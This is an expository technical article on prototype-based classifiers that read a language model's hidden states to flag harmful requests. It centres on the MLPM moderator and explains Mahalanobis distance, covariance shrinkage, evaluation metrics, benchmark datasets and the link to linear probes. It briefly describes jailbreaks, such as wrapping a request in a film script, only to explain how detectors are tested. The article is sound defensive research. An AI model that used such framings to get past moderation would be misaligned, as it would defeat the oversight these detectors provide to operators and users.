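# Prototype-based classifiers on the hidden states of language models: detecting harmful requests, including new categories

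## Class prototypes and the hidden states they summarise

A prototype classifier represents each class by one typical point, the prototype, and gives a new item the label of the nearest prototype. Since 2025, researchers have used such classifiers to moderate large language models. The two classes are harmful and benign requests, and the points are hidden states, which are lists of numbers that the model already computes as it processes a request. If a new request lies nearer to the harmful prototype, the operator can stop it before the model writes an answer.

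The central example is the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), which Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* as a filter for incoming requests that needs little compute. Nobody can collect examples of every kind of harm in advance, so a detector built on examples of fraud and malware is much more useful if it also catches requests about, say, self-harm. The main question about the method is whether prototypes can do this, and why they might.

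### From a request to a hidden state

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "How do I pick a lock?" is about seven tokens. The model first assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each vector has 4,096 entries.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that Llama model. Each layer changes every token's vector in two steps. The attention step adds a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. The feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately and adds the result. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. A request of 20 tokens therefore produces 640 hidden states in the Llama model, 20 at each layer. In the early layers, the vector for "lock" is much the same in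 a question about burglary as in one about canals, but by the later layers the context has changed it.

Detectors usually take the hidden state of the last token because it can draw on the whole request. In the attention step, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the hidden state of "pick" cannot depend on the word "lock" that follows it. The model also computes the first word of its answer from the last token's hidden state. When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, that first word often begins either a refusal or a helpful reply, so the training tends to push information about harm into this hidden state.

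The last token's final hidden state may still not hold this information in a usable form, since the same vector has to carry everything the model needs to reply. But *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (2025), the workshop paper that MLPM grew out of, reported that this vector was enough for a detector with robust performance and few false alarms on benign data.

### The nearest-mean rule

To build a prototype at one layer, a developer runs the example requests through the model, keeps the last token's hidden state for each, and averages within each class. If $h_i^{(c)}$ is the hidden state of the $i$-th example of class $c$, and the class has $N_c$ examples, the prototype is the class mean

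$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} h_i^{(c)}.$$

A new request with hidden state $h$ gets the label of the class whose mean is closest:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c}\, d(h, \mu_c),$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance, in the simplest case the ordinary straight-line one.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096. Three harmful examples lie at (4, 3), (5, 5) and (6, 4), and their mean is (5, 4). Three benign examples lie at (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2), and their mean is (1, 2). A new request has the hidden state (4, 2). Its distance to the harmful mean is √(1² + 2²), about 2.2, and its distance to the benign mean is 3, so the rule labels it harmful. The points at equal distance from both means form the line 2x + y = 9, and the rule labels everything on the harmful mean's side of that line harmful.

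The rule is easy to update. If a fourth harmful example is added at (9, 0), the harmful mean moves to (6, 3), and no other part of the classifier needs retraining. But the rule cannot answer "neither". A request at (20, −25) is more than 32 units from both means and resembles none of the six original examples, yet the original rule labels it harmful because the harmful mean is slightly closer (32.7 against 33.0). A request from an unfamiliar category of harm will also always receive one of the two labels, so a correct label may reflect either real resemblance to the harmful examples or luck.

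### What counts as harmful

Chrabąszcz and colleagues treat a request as harmful if it can lead the model to produce an unsafe response. What counts as unsafe depends on the safety policy in use. For example, a question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller is routine in a tool for hospital pharmacists but alarming in a homework app for teenagers. Safety policies also differ in their harm categories, which are topics such as fraud, malware or self-harm. Among the datasets below, Aegis uses 13 categories and OpenAI's moderation set uses eight.

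A prototype classifier gets its policy from the labels on its examples. If the policy permits gambling advice, questions about gambling count as benign examples and pull the benign mean towards them, so the classifier is built to let such questions through. To forbid such advice later, an operator has to relabel those examples and recompute both means, which takes little time.

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model complies when it would otherwise refuse, for example by presenting the request as a scene in a film script. Topic and wording can vary independently. A question about weapons belongs to the same harm category whether the user asks it directly or hides it in a story. A detector's success on familiar categories in new wording is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed on new categories in familiar wording, and vice versa.

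### Guard models and detectors inside the model

Many operators screen requests with a guard model, a separate language model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. These models are accurate but need a lot of memory and computation. *HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports that a guard with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory. A guard also has no access to the internal states of the model it protects, and it has to process each request from scratch even though the protected model processes it anyway.

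A detector on hidden states avoids a second pass over the request because the states it needs already exist by the end of prefill. In this stage, the model runs the whole request through its layers before writing the first word of an answer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues estimate that MLPM adds less than 0.001% to the computation of prefill. A class mean for one layer of the Llama model is 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. Building the detector requires one pass through the model per example, with no text generation and no change to the model's weights.

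However, the operator of a prototype detector needs access to the model's hidden states, which a customer who reaches a commercial model only through its text interface normally lacks. Prototypes from one model are also useless in another, because the 4,096 positions in the vector have no common meaning across models, so the operator must compute new averages whenever the model changes. A guard model avoids both problems because it takes plain text and works in front of any system. A prototype detector also can be no better than the model it sits in. Chrabąszcz and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation, and they intend MLPM as one part of a larger safety system.

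Hidden states can also be used without prototypes. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes SIREN, a detector that selects safety-related neurons across layers and combines them with learned weights. In its tests, SIREN substantially outperformed open guard models while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters. SIREN's and MLPM's developers each tested their own system, but the results from these two different designs suggest that hidden states contain enough information to compete with a dedicated guard model.

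### How to score a detector

This kind of detector scores each request, for instance by its distance to the benign mean minus its distance to the harmful mean, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The invented counts below show one detector's results at two thresholds, on 100 harmful and 1,000 benign requests.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed |
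|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 60 | 940 |
| High | 55 | 45 | 10 | 990 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches. At the low threshold, precision is 90/150, or 60%, and recall is 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. It equals 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed harmful requests), which here is 180/(180 + 60 + 10), or 72%.

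The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR) is the share of harmful requests the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of benign ones. The high threshold meets this condition, flagging 10 of 1,000 benign requests, and the detector then catches 55% of the harmful ones. Operators care about this figure because most of their traffic is benign. A service that receives a million benign requests a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily even at the high threshold, and 60,000 at the low one.

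AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, the detector in the table could have an AUROC of 0.96 and still miss 45 in 100 harmful requests at the threshold a busy service would choose.

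### The datasets

Chrabąszcz and colleagues judge detectors by their average F1 on eight test sets. WildGuardMix contains plain and adversarially worded requests, both harmful and benign, and its training portion supplies the examples for MLPM in most experiments. WildJailbreak is synthetic, and its test set contains only adversarially worded requests. Aegis contains exchanges between people and a language model, labelled for safety. ToxicChat contains real user queries to an open-source chatbot, labelled for toxicity. The OpenAI moderation set pairs prompts with harm labels. HarmBench contains harmful prompts for testing whether models will comply, and SimpleSafetyTests has 100 harmful prompts in five areas. XSTest uses safe requests that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a process on a computer, to check for overcaution.

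The datasets AdvBench and Alpaca also recur in this literature. AdvBench has about 500 harmful instructions that researchers first assembled to study jailbreaks. Alpaca contains ordinary instructions, so it is useful for counting false alarms.

The eight test sets have very different proportions of harmful and benign requests, which affects F1. For comparison, the last column below gives the F1 of a detector that flags every request, calculated from the counts that Chrabąszcz and colleagues report.

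| Test set | Benign | Harmful | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 945 | 754 | 61.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 210 | 2,000 | 95.0% |
| Aegis | 126 | 233 | 78.7% |
| ToxicChat | 2,491 | 362 | 22.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 1,158 | 522 | 47.4% |
| HarmBench | 0 | 239 | 100% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| XSTest | 249 | 197 | 61.3% |

The last column averages 70.8%, so an average F1 in the eighties on this suite is less impressive than it sounds. A high score on WildJailbreak or HarmBench is hard to interpret without a separate count of false alarms. An F1 that sounds passable can also hide many misses. The guard model Aegis-Guard-D scores 70.5% on HarmBench but missed 109 of the 239 harmful prompts.

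Differing policies probably affect the results too. Llama Guard 3 has a higher F1 than WildGuard on the OpenAI moderation set (79% against 72%) but a lower one on Aegis (72% against 90%). Differences in writing style between the sets may explain some of this, but we should also expect a guard trained under one definition of harm to score lower under another, and the same applies to a prototype.

### From image recognition to moderation

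The nearest-mean rule was used in image recognition long before anyone applied it to language models. *Metric Learning for Large Scale Image Classification* (Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues, 2012) and its longer version, *Distance-Based Image Classification* (2013), applied it to photo collections that kept growing. The standard linear classifiers of the time needed a lot of computation to retrain whenever a new category appeared, whereas a nearest-mean classifier needed only one more average. Trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, it performed about as well as the linear classifiers. A distance measure learned on those classes also gave competitive results on a collection with 10,000 classes.

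In the main experiments of Mensink and colleagues, each new class had its own images and its own mean. Moderation calls for a stronger kind of generalisation. The hope is that harmful requests from a category with no examples will fall near a mean computed from other categories.

*iCaRL* (2016), a method for teaching a neural network new classes one after another, applied the same rule to the network's internal features and used the term "prototype vector" for the class mean. The rule extends easily to language models, because their hidden states are also internal features.

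MLPM reached its present form in three stages. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) first posted the preprint on 22 February 2025 and presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but…*. They had noticed that models could recognise a request as unsafe and still answer it, so they used a light classifier to pick out unsafe requests and a more cautious model to handle only those. They compared several classifier designs and had not yet settled on prototypes.

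The 7 July 2025 revision of *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?* settled on class prototypes. In it, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) introduced the Latent Prototype Moderator, which used prototypes from a single layer and which they described as training-free. The February 2026 version uses several layers and learns how much weight to give each, so it involves a little training. ICML published it later that year.

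Chrabąszcz and colleagues say they were the first to apply the nearest-mean rule to the safety of language models. Their claim covers only this application, as the underlying methods are older. Others have since found similar uses. *HatePrototypes* (2026) builds class prototypes for hate speech from as few as 50 examples per class, and finds that they transfer between explicit hate and implicit hate, which avoids open slurs.

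Both prototype versions of the moderator use Mahalanobis distance instead of straight-line distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the data vary a lot. This also follows the work on images, where Mensink and colleagues found that the method's success depends critically on the distance measure.

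## Measuring distance to a prototype

Euclidean (straight-line) distance gives the same weight to a difference in any of a hidden state's 4,096 numbers. This is a problem when some numbers vary far more than others. Suppose one number mostly reflects the length of a request and often differs from its class average by 4, while another rarely differs from its own by more than 2. A gap of 4 in the first number is then much weaker evidence about harm than a gap of 2 in the second, but Euclidean distance counts it as twice as large.

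A hidden state with only these two numbers shows how the nearest-mean rule can go wrong. The benign prototype is (0, 0), the harmful prototype is (4, 2), and a new request has the hidden state (4, 0). The request is 2 away from the harmful prototype and 4 away from the benign one, so the rule labels it harmful. But it differs from the benign prototype only in the first number, where a gap of 4 is common, and from the harmful prototype only in the second, where a gap of 2 is rare. The request would therefore be typical of the benign class but unusual for the harmful one.

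### Covariance and Mahalanobis distance

To correct for this, a developer must first measure how much each number varies. The variance of a number is the average squared deviation from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If the variances in the example above are 16 and 1, the standard deviations are 4 and 1. The covariance of two numbers is the average product of their deviations, which is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For the Llama model's hidden states, it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

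MLPM uses one shared covariance for both classes:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\left(h_i^{(c)}-\mu_c\right)\left(h_i^{(c)}-\mu_c\right)^{\top}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of examples, and each example's deviation is from the mean of its own class. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns against confusing this matrix with the covariance of the whole dataset. In the six examples used earlier to illustrate the nearest-mean rule, the first number has a variance of 0.67 around the class means but 4.67 around the overall mean, because the gap between the two classes then counts as spread. In a two-class problem, using the whole-dataset covariance by mistake would leave the labels unchanged but make the classifier much less confident in them.

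The Mahalanobis distance from a hidden state to a prototype is

$$d_M(h,\mu_c)=\sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}.$$

Multiplying by the inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the matrix equivalent of division. If all covariances are zero, the formula divides the difference in each number by that number's standard deviation and then measures straight-line distance. This reverses the result for the request at (4, 0).

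| Distance from the request | To the benign prototype (0, 0) | To the harmful prototype (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 4 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis | 4/4 = 1 | 2/1 = 2 |
| Mahalanobis, squared | 1 | 4 |

The inverse also accounts for numbers that move together. In the six earlier examples, the two numbers tend to rise together within each class. A request that is 1 above a class mean in both numbers follows this pattern, and its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 2. A request that is 1 above the mean in the first number and 1 below it in the second breaks the pattern, and its squared distance is 6, even though both requests are the same straight-line distance from the mean.

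### From distances to a probability

A label alone doesn't tell an operator how close the decision was. Chrabąszcz and colleagues therefore turn the distances into a probability with Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). This method assumes that the hidden states of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, centred on the class mean. With $k$ dimensions, the density of class $c$ at the point $h$ is

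$$p(h\mid c)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^k\,|\Sigma|}}\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\, d_M(h,\mu_c)^2\right).$$

The determinant $|\Sigma|$ measures the overall volume of the spread. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the prior $\pi_c$, which is the share of requests that the operator expects to belong to class $c$, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because both classes have the same covariance, the fraction in front of the exponential is identical for both and cancels:

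$$P(c\mid h)=\frac{\pi_c\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 d_M(h,\mu_c)^2\right)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 d_M(h,\mu_j)^2\right)}.$$

The comparison is simpler in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the harmful probability divided by the benign one:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid h)}{P(\text{benign}\mid h)}=\tfrac12\left(d_{\text{benign}}^2-d_{\text{harmful}}^2\right)+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{harmful}}}{\pi_{\text{benign}}}.$$

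With equal priors, the request at (4, 0) has log-odds of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so its probability of being harmful is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 0.18. If the operator expects only one request in 1,000 to be harmful, the last term subtracts another 6.9 and the probability falls to about 0.0002. The prior shifts every request's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking of requests or the detector's AUROC. Chrabąszcz and colleagues leave the prior out, which treats the classes as equally common, and an operator can correct for this by moving the alarm threshold.

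Equation 4 of the February 2026 preprint omits the minus sign and the square from this probability, so the probability of a class is proportional to exp(d) and grows with distance. Taken literally, the formula would give the request at (4, 0) a 73% probability of being harmful because the harmful prototype is farther away. Restoring only the minus sign would correct the label but not the probability. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical Mahalanobis distance under the Gaussian assumption is about 64, and without the square the log-odds would be roughly 64 times too small. The equation is almost certainly a misprint, because GDA implies the negative squared distance and the stored quantities listed in the preprint's appendix come from expanding the squared distance.

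### The Gaussian assumption and unusual requests

The combination of class means, a shared covariance and GDA comes from work on image recognition. Lee, Lee and colleagues applied it to the internal features of trained image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Such classifiers usually end in a softmax layer, which converts the features into class probabilities. Lee and colleagues expected the features to be roughly Gaussian because GDA with a shared covariance produces probabilities of the same form. This inference is loose, since other distributions also lead to that form. But they also found that replacing the softmax layer with the Mahalanobis rule did not reduce accuracy.

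The assumption has less support in moderation. A language model's softmax layer is trained to choose the next token, not to sort requests into harmful and benign. Requests about fraud and requests about self-harm may also form separate clusters within the harmful class, whereas a Gaussian has a single centre. If the assumption fails, the nearest-mean rule can still label most requests correctly, but its probabilities become unreliable. Treating them as scores and setting the threshold on real traffic is safer.

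Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. They scored each image by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean and rejected images that were too far from every class. In one test, they gave photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis score rejected 55% of the house numbers, compared with 32% for the classifier's own confidence and 87% for ODIN, the best existing method. Slightly adjusting each image raised the Mahalanobis score's rejection rate to 92%, combining scores from several layers raised it to 91%, and doing both raised it to 96%.

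The same use of distance would catch the earlier request at (20, −25), which resembled none of the six examples but still received a label. With the shared covariance of those examples, its squared Mahalanobis distance is 3,002 to the harmful mean and 3,206 to the benign mean. GDA uses only the difference between these distances, so the log-odds are 102 and the request appears almost certainly harmful. A typical class member's squared distance to its own mean is about equal to the number of dimensions, here 2, so a value of 3,002 is a clear sign that the request belongs to neither class. MLPM uses only the difference, to label requests, but an operator could also use the smaller distance to decide which requests need a second check.

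### Estimating the covariance from few examples

A covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers is symmetric, so it has about 8.4 million distinct values, which a few hundred examples cannot determine. With 500 examples in two classes, the deviations from the class means span at most 498 directions, two fewer than the number of examples, because the deviations within each class must add up to zero. The estimated variance is zero in at least 3,598 other directions, so the matrix has no inverse. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance and therefore cannot be computed from this matrix.

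The covariance matrix becomes invertible with fewer examples than a good estimate requires. With 5,000 examples, every direction has some estimated variance, but the smallest estimates tend to be far too low. If the true variance in some direction is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.0001, a squared difference in that direction counts 100 times too much. Chrabąszcz and colleagues chose a shared covariance for the two classes to save memory. This also eases the estimation problem, because separate covariances would double the number of values to estimate.

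The usual repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that treats all directions alike:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\bar v\,I.$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Any $\alpha$ above zero lifts every variance above zero, so the inverse exists. A ridge-type estimator also adds a constant to every variance, but doesn't first scale the original matrix down. With a suitable constant, it gives the same labels. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a ridge-type estimator that Kubokawa and Srivastava developed in 2008 for covariance estimates that have no inverse.

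In the two-number example the average variance is 8.5, and different amounts of shrinkage give these results for the request at (4, 0):

| α | Variances used | Squared distance to benign | Squared distance to harmful | P(harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 and 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 15.25 and 1.75 | 1.05 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.32 | 13.6 and 3.4 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8.5 and 8.5 | 1.88 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

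At full shrinkage, the estimated variance is the same in every direction, so Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance multiplied by a constant. The classifier labels the request harmful, as it did at the start.

The example works without shrinkage because its two variances are known exactly. Shrinkage close to zero becomes a problem when there are more dimensions than examples. The class means usually differ a little in directions where the examples show no spread within their classes. Dividing by a variance near zero makes these accidental differences enormous, and the classifier then relies on them almost entirely. It separates the examples it was built from perfectly and with extreme confidence, and would do so even if their labels were random. A developer therefore has to choose the amount of shrinkage by testing on requests that were not used to compute the class means.

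In *FeCAM*, Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already combined Mahalanobis distance to prototypes with covariance shrinkage, for image classifiers that learn new classes one after another without keeping old examples. The network had not learned its features for the new classes, and the features of those classes also spread out in different ways. Shrinkage and two other corrections improved the covariance estimates, and the method outperformed earlier ones by significant margins without further training. Prototypes for moderation also describe classes the network did not learn as such. Goswami and colleagues note that if further training changes the features, the covariances go out of date along with the means, and this limit applies to moderation too.

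MLPM's results suggest that its ridge-type estimator works well with small samples. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained it on 100 randomly drawn examples, too few to show any variation in nearly 4,000 of the Llama model's 4,096 directions. The full detector, which uses several layers, still reached an average F1 of 82.7% with the Llama model, against 88.1% with all the training data. They attribute this efficiency to Mahalanobis distance, but they compared MLPM only with detectors of other designs, not with a Euclidean version of MLPM, so the result does not isolate the effect of the distance.

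### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance compared

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared distance measures while keeping everything else fixed. They used the full training data and built prototypes from only the last layer of each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average F1 over the eight test sets.

| Model | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 77.17 | 86.25 | 9.08 |
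| Mistral | 77.39 | 84.18 | 6.79 |
| OLMo2 | 83.61 | 89.44 | 5.83 |
| Qwen3 | 74.97 | 85.36 | 10.39 |

A detector that flags every request averages 70.8% on these sets, only about four points below the Euclidean version on Qwen3. Changing the distance measure raised F1 in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and test set. F1 fell slightly in the other three, two on the OpenAI moderation set and one on ToxicChat.

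These gains are also the best evidence here that hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. If the variance were the same in all directions, the two distances would give identical labels. The test does not show how uneven the variation is or which properties of a request cause it.

The largest gains came on sets where most or all requests are harmful. On WildJailbreak, F1 rose by 12 to 17 points depending on the model. On HarmBench, the Llama detector missed 78 of 239 harmful prompts with Euclidean distance and four with Mahalanobis distance. A detector can score well on such sets by flagging more requests overall, so these gains might reflect only a shift in the effective threshold. The ToxicChat results make this less likely, because about seven in eight of its requests are benign and extra false alarms would lower the score. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 51% to 65% with Llama,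 from 45% to 57% with Mistral and from 59% to 75% with OLMo2, but stayed at about 67% with Qwen3. Comparing AUROC would help separate better ranking from a better threshold, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues report only F1 for this test.

### Cosine distance

Cosine distance is another common way to compare vectors inside neural networks. It depends only on the angle between them:

$$d_{\cos}(h,\mu_c)=1-\frac{h^{\top}\mu_c}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert \mu_c\rVert}.$$

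Cosine distance ignores the length of both vectors, so it treats (4, 2) and (400, 200) as identical. This helps if length reflects something irrelevant, but it discards useful information if length separates the classes. In the six-example illustration, one benign example lies at (1, 1), a Euclidean distance of 1 from the benign mean at (1, 2). Cosine distance would label it harmful because it points in almost the same direction as the harmful mean at (5, 4).

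Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is. Adding the same vector to every hidden state changes the angles but leaves Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances unchanged. If the hidden states share a large common component, they point in nearly the same direction, so a developer has to subtract the overall mean before the angles are informative. In the other two-number example, the benign prototype is at (0, 0), which has no direction, so its cosine distance to any request is undefined. Cosine distance ignores length, but it does not correct for uneven variance between directions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

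### Storage

Mahalanobis distance seems to require a lot of storage. The inverse covariance matrix for one layer of the Llama model has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million. At two bytes per entry (half precision), the matrix takes about 34 megabytes per layer and over a gigabyte for all 32 layers.

A moderator can avoid nearly all of this cost. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$d_M(h,\mu_c)^2=h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h-2\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h+\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

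The first term is the same for both classes and cancels when the detector subtracts one squared distance from the other. The remaining two terms are linear in $h$, so the boundary between the classes is flat. Apart from $h$, they contain only the vector $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and the number $\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, which the developer can compute in advance. For the harmful prototype at (4, 2), the vector is (4/16, 2/1) = (0.25, 2) and the number is 5. For the benign prototype at (0, 0), both are zero. The log-odds for the request at (4, 0) are then 0.25 × 4 + 2 × 0 − 5/2 = −1.5, as before.

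For two classes, this means storing about 16 kilobytes per layer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues estimate 24 kilobytes per layer, or 768 kilobytes if the detector uses all 32 layers. (Their appendix gives the count of stored numbers per layer as 3d² + 1, where d is 4,096. That would take about 100 megabytes, whereas 24 kilobytes matches 3d + 1, so the exponent looks like another misprint.)

The developer still needs the full covariance matrix to update the detector. A new example changes only one mean under Euclidean distance, but under Mahalanobis distance it also changes the covariance, and therefore both precomputed vectors. Lee and colleagues describe how to add a new class with little computation by averaging the old shared covariance with that of the new class. The developer can keep the full matrix on disk for updates, and the running detector never has to load it.

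The shortcut rules out flagging requests that resemble neither class, because the term that cancels, $h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$, is needed to calculate a request's absolute distance from each prototype. An operator who wants that check has to keep the full inverse in memory for at least one layer. This takes 34 megabytes per layer, which is small compared with the 16 gigabytes the Llama model occupies.

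## How prototype classifiers relate to linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of a model whose own weights stay unchanged. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and labels the request harmful if the total is above zero:

$$s(h)=w^{\top}h+b.$$

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what information each layer of a neural network contains. A classifier with two prototypes is also a linear probe if both classes share one covariance, even though it classifies a request by comparing it with two typical points.

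### Why two prototypes make a linear probe

Let $\mu_+$ be the harmful prototype and $\mu_-$ the benign one. With equal priors, the log-odds simplify as before, because the term $h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ cancels:

$$\tfrac12\left(d_M(h,\mu_-)^2-d_M(h,\mu_+)^2\right)=(\mu_+-\mu_-)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\left(\mu_+^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_+-\mu_-^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_-\right).$$

This has the form $w^{\top}h+b$, with

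$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-),\qquad b=-\tfrac12\,w^{\top}(\mu_++\mu_-).$$

The weights are the inverse covariance times the difference of means, and the bias makes the score zero halfway between the prototypes. Unequal priors change only the bias.

In the earlier two-number example, the prototypes are (0, 0) and (4, 2) and the variances are 16 and 1. The weights are therefore 4/16 = 0.25 and 2/1 = 2, and the bias is −½(0.25 × 4 + 2 × 2) = −2.5. The request at (4, 0) scores −1.5, as before.

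Euclidean distance corresponds to an identity covariance, so the weights are simply the difference of means, (4, 2). The bias is then −10 and the same request scores 6, which makes it harmful. The six examples used to introduce the nearest-mean rule happen to have the same difference of means, which makes the effect of the covariance easy to compare:

| Example | Covariance | Weights | Bias | Boundary |
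|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes (0, 0) and (4, 2) | Identity | 4 and 2 | −10 | 2x + y = 5 |
| Prototypes (0, 0) and (4, 2) | Variances 16 and 1 | 0.25 and 2 | −2.5 | 0.25x + 2y = 2.5 |
| Six examples | Identity | 4 and 2 | −18 | 2x + y = 9 |
| Six examples | Estimated from the examples | 6 and 0 | −18 | x = 3 |

In the last row, the second number has a weight of 0, although its mean is 2 higher for harmful requests. Within each class, a request that is 1 higher in the first number is on average 0.5 higher in the second. The harmful mean is 4 higher in the first number, so this pattern predicts the full gap of 2 in the second. The second number therefore adds no evidence beyond the first. A request at (2, 6) is classified as harmful under Euclidean distance (score 2) but benign under Mahalanobis distance (score −6).

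The equivalence also holds in the other direction. For any linear probe with weight vector $w$, we can take a point on its boundary and add and subtract $w/2$ to get two prototypes. With Euclidean distance, these prototypes reproduce the probe exactly, though they may not resemble any real request. A prototype classifier is distinctive because its points are class means.

### Where the equivalence ends

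If each class has its own covariance, the terms quadratic in $h$ no longer cancel, so the boundary is curved. Suppose each hidden state were a single number, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for benign requests, and a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 for harmful ones. With equal priors, the classifier would label a request benign between about −2.6 and 1.2 and harmful outside that range. A linear probe can't do this, because its score can only rise or only fall as the number increases.

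A classifier with several prototypes per class is also not equivalent to a linear probe. With harmful prototypes at 0 and 10 and a benign one at 5, the nearest-prototype rule again labels both ends of the line harmful. In two or more dimensions, the boundary consists of flat pieces joined at corners.

Combining layers can also make a prototype classifier nonlinear. MLPM contains a linear probe at each layer, but it converts each layer's log-odds into a probability before weighting and adding the layers. This conversion is not linear, so the full MLPM is not a linear probe. If MLPM added the weighted log-odds instead, it would be a single linear probe on the hidden states of all layers joined end to end.

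### Two ways to find the weights

For a single layer, a prototype classifier and an ordinary linear probe differ in how the developer finds the weights. For a prototype classifier, the developer estimates the means and the covariance, which describe where each class's hidden states lie, and then calculates the boundary from them. Statisticians call this generative fitting. For an ordinary linear probe, the developer uses discriminative fitting, which looks for a good boundary directly, without describing the classes.

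The standard discriminative method is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, exactly as GDA does, and searches for the weights and bias that minimise

$$L(w,b)=-\sum_i\Big[y_i\log\sigma(s_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(s_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a benign one. Each step of the search changes the weights in proportion to the sum of $(y_i-\sigma(s_i))\,h_i$. An example that the probe already labels correctly with high confidence therefore has almost no influence, while one near the boundary or on the wrong side has a lot.

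Class means, by contrast, weight every example equally. In the earlier illustration, adding a fourth harmful example at (9, 0) moved the harmful mean and therefore the boundary. A probe with weights (4, 2) and bias −18 already gives that example a score of 18, which puts its predicted probability of being harmful only about 1 in 66 million below 1. Adding the example to the logistic regression would therefore barely change the probe.

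Which behaviour is better depends on the data. If each class is Gaussian, an example far from the boundary helps locate its class. But if the harmful class contains a cluster of unusually blunt requests, they will shift the class mean towards them and may worsen the boundary for subtler requests.

Logistic regression, like the covariance estimate, needs a safeguard when examples are scarce. Once it separates the examples perfectly, it can keep lowering its loss by increasing the weights without limit. Developers prevent this by penalizing large weights, which serves a similar purpose to shrinkage.

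### Few examples and many

Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2002) is the classic comparison of the two approaches. It compares logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. When the features are Gaussian with variances shared across classes, naive Bayes is a prototype classifier with a diagonal covariance matrix.

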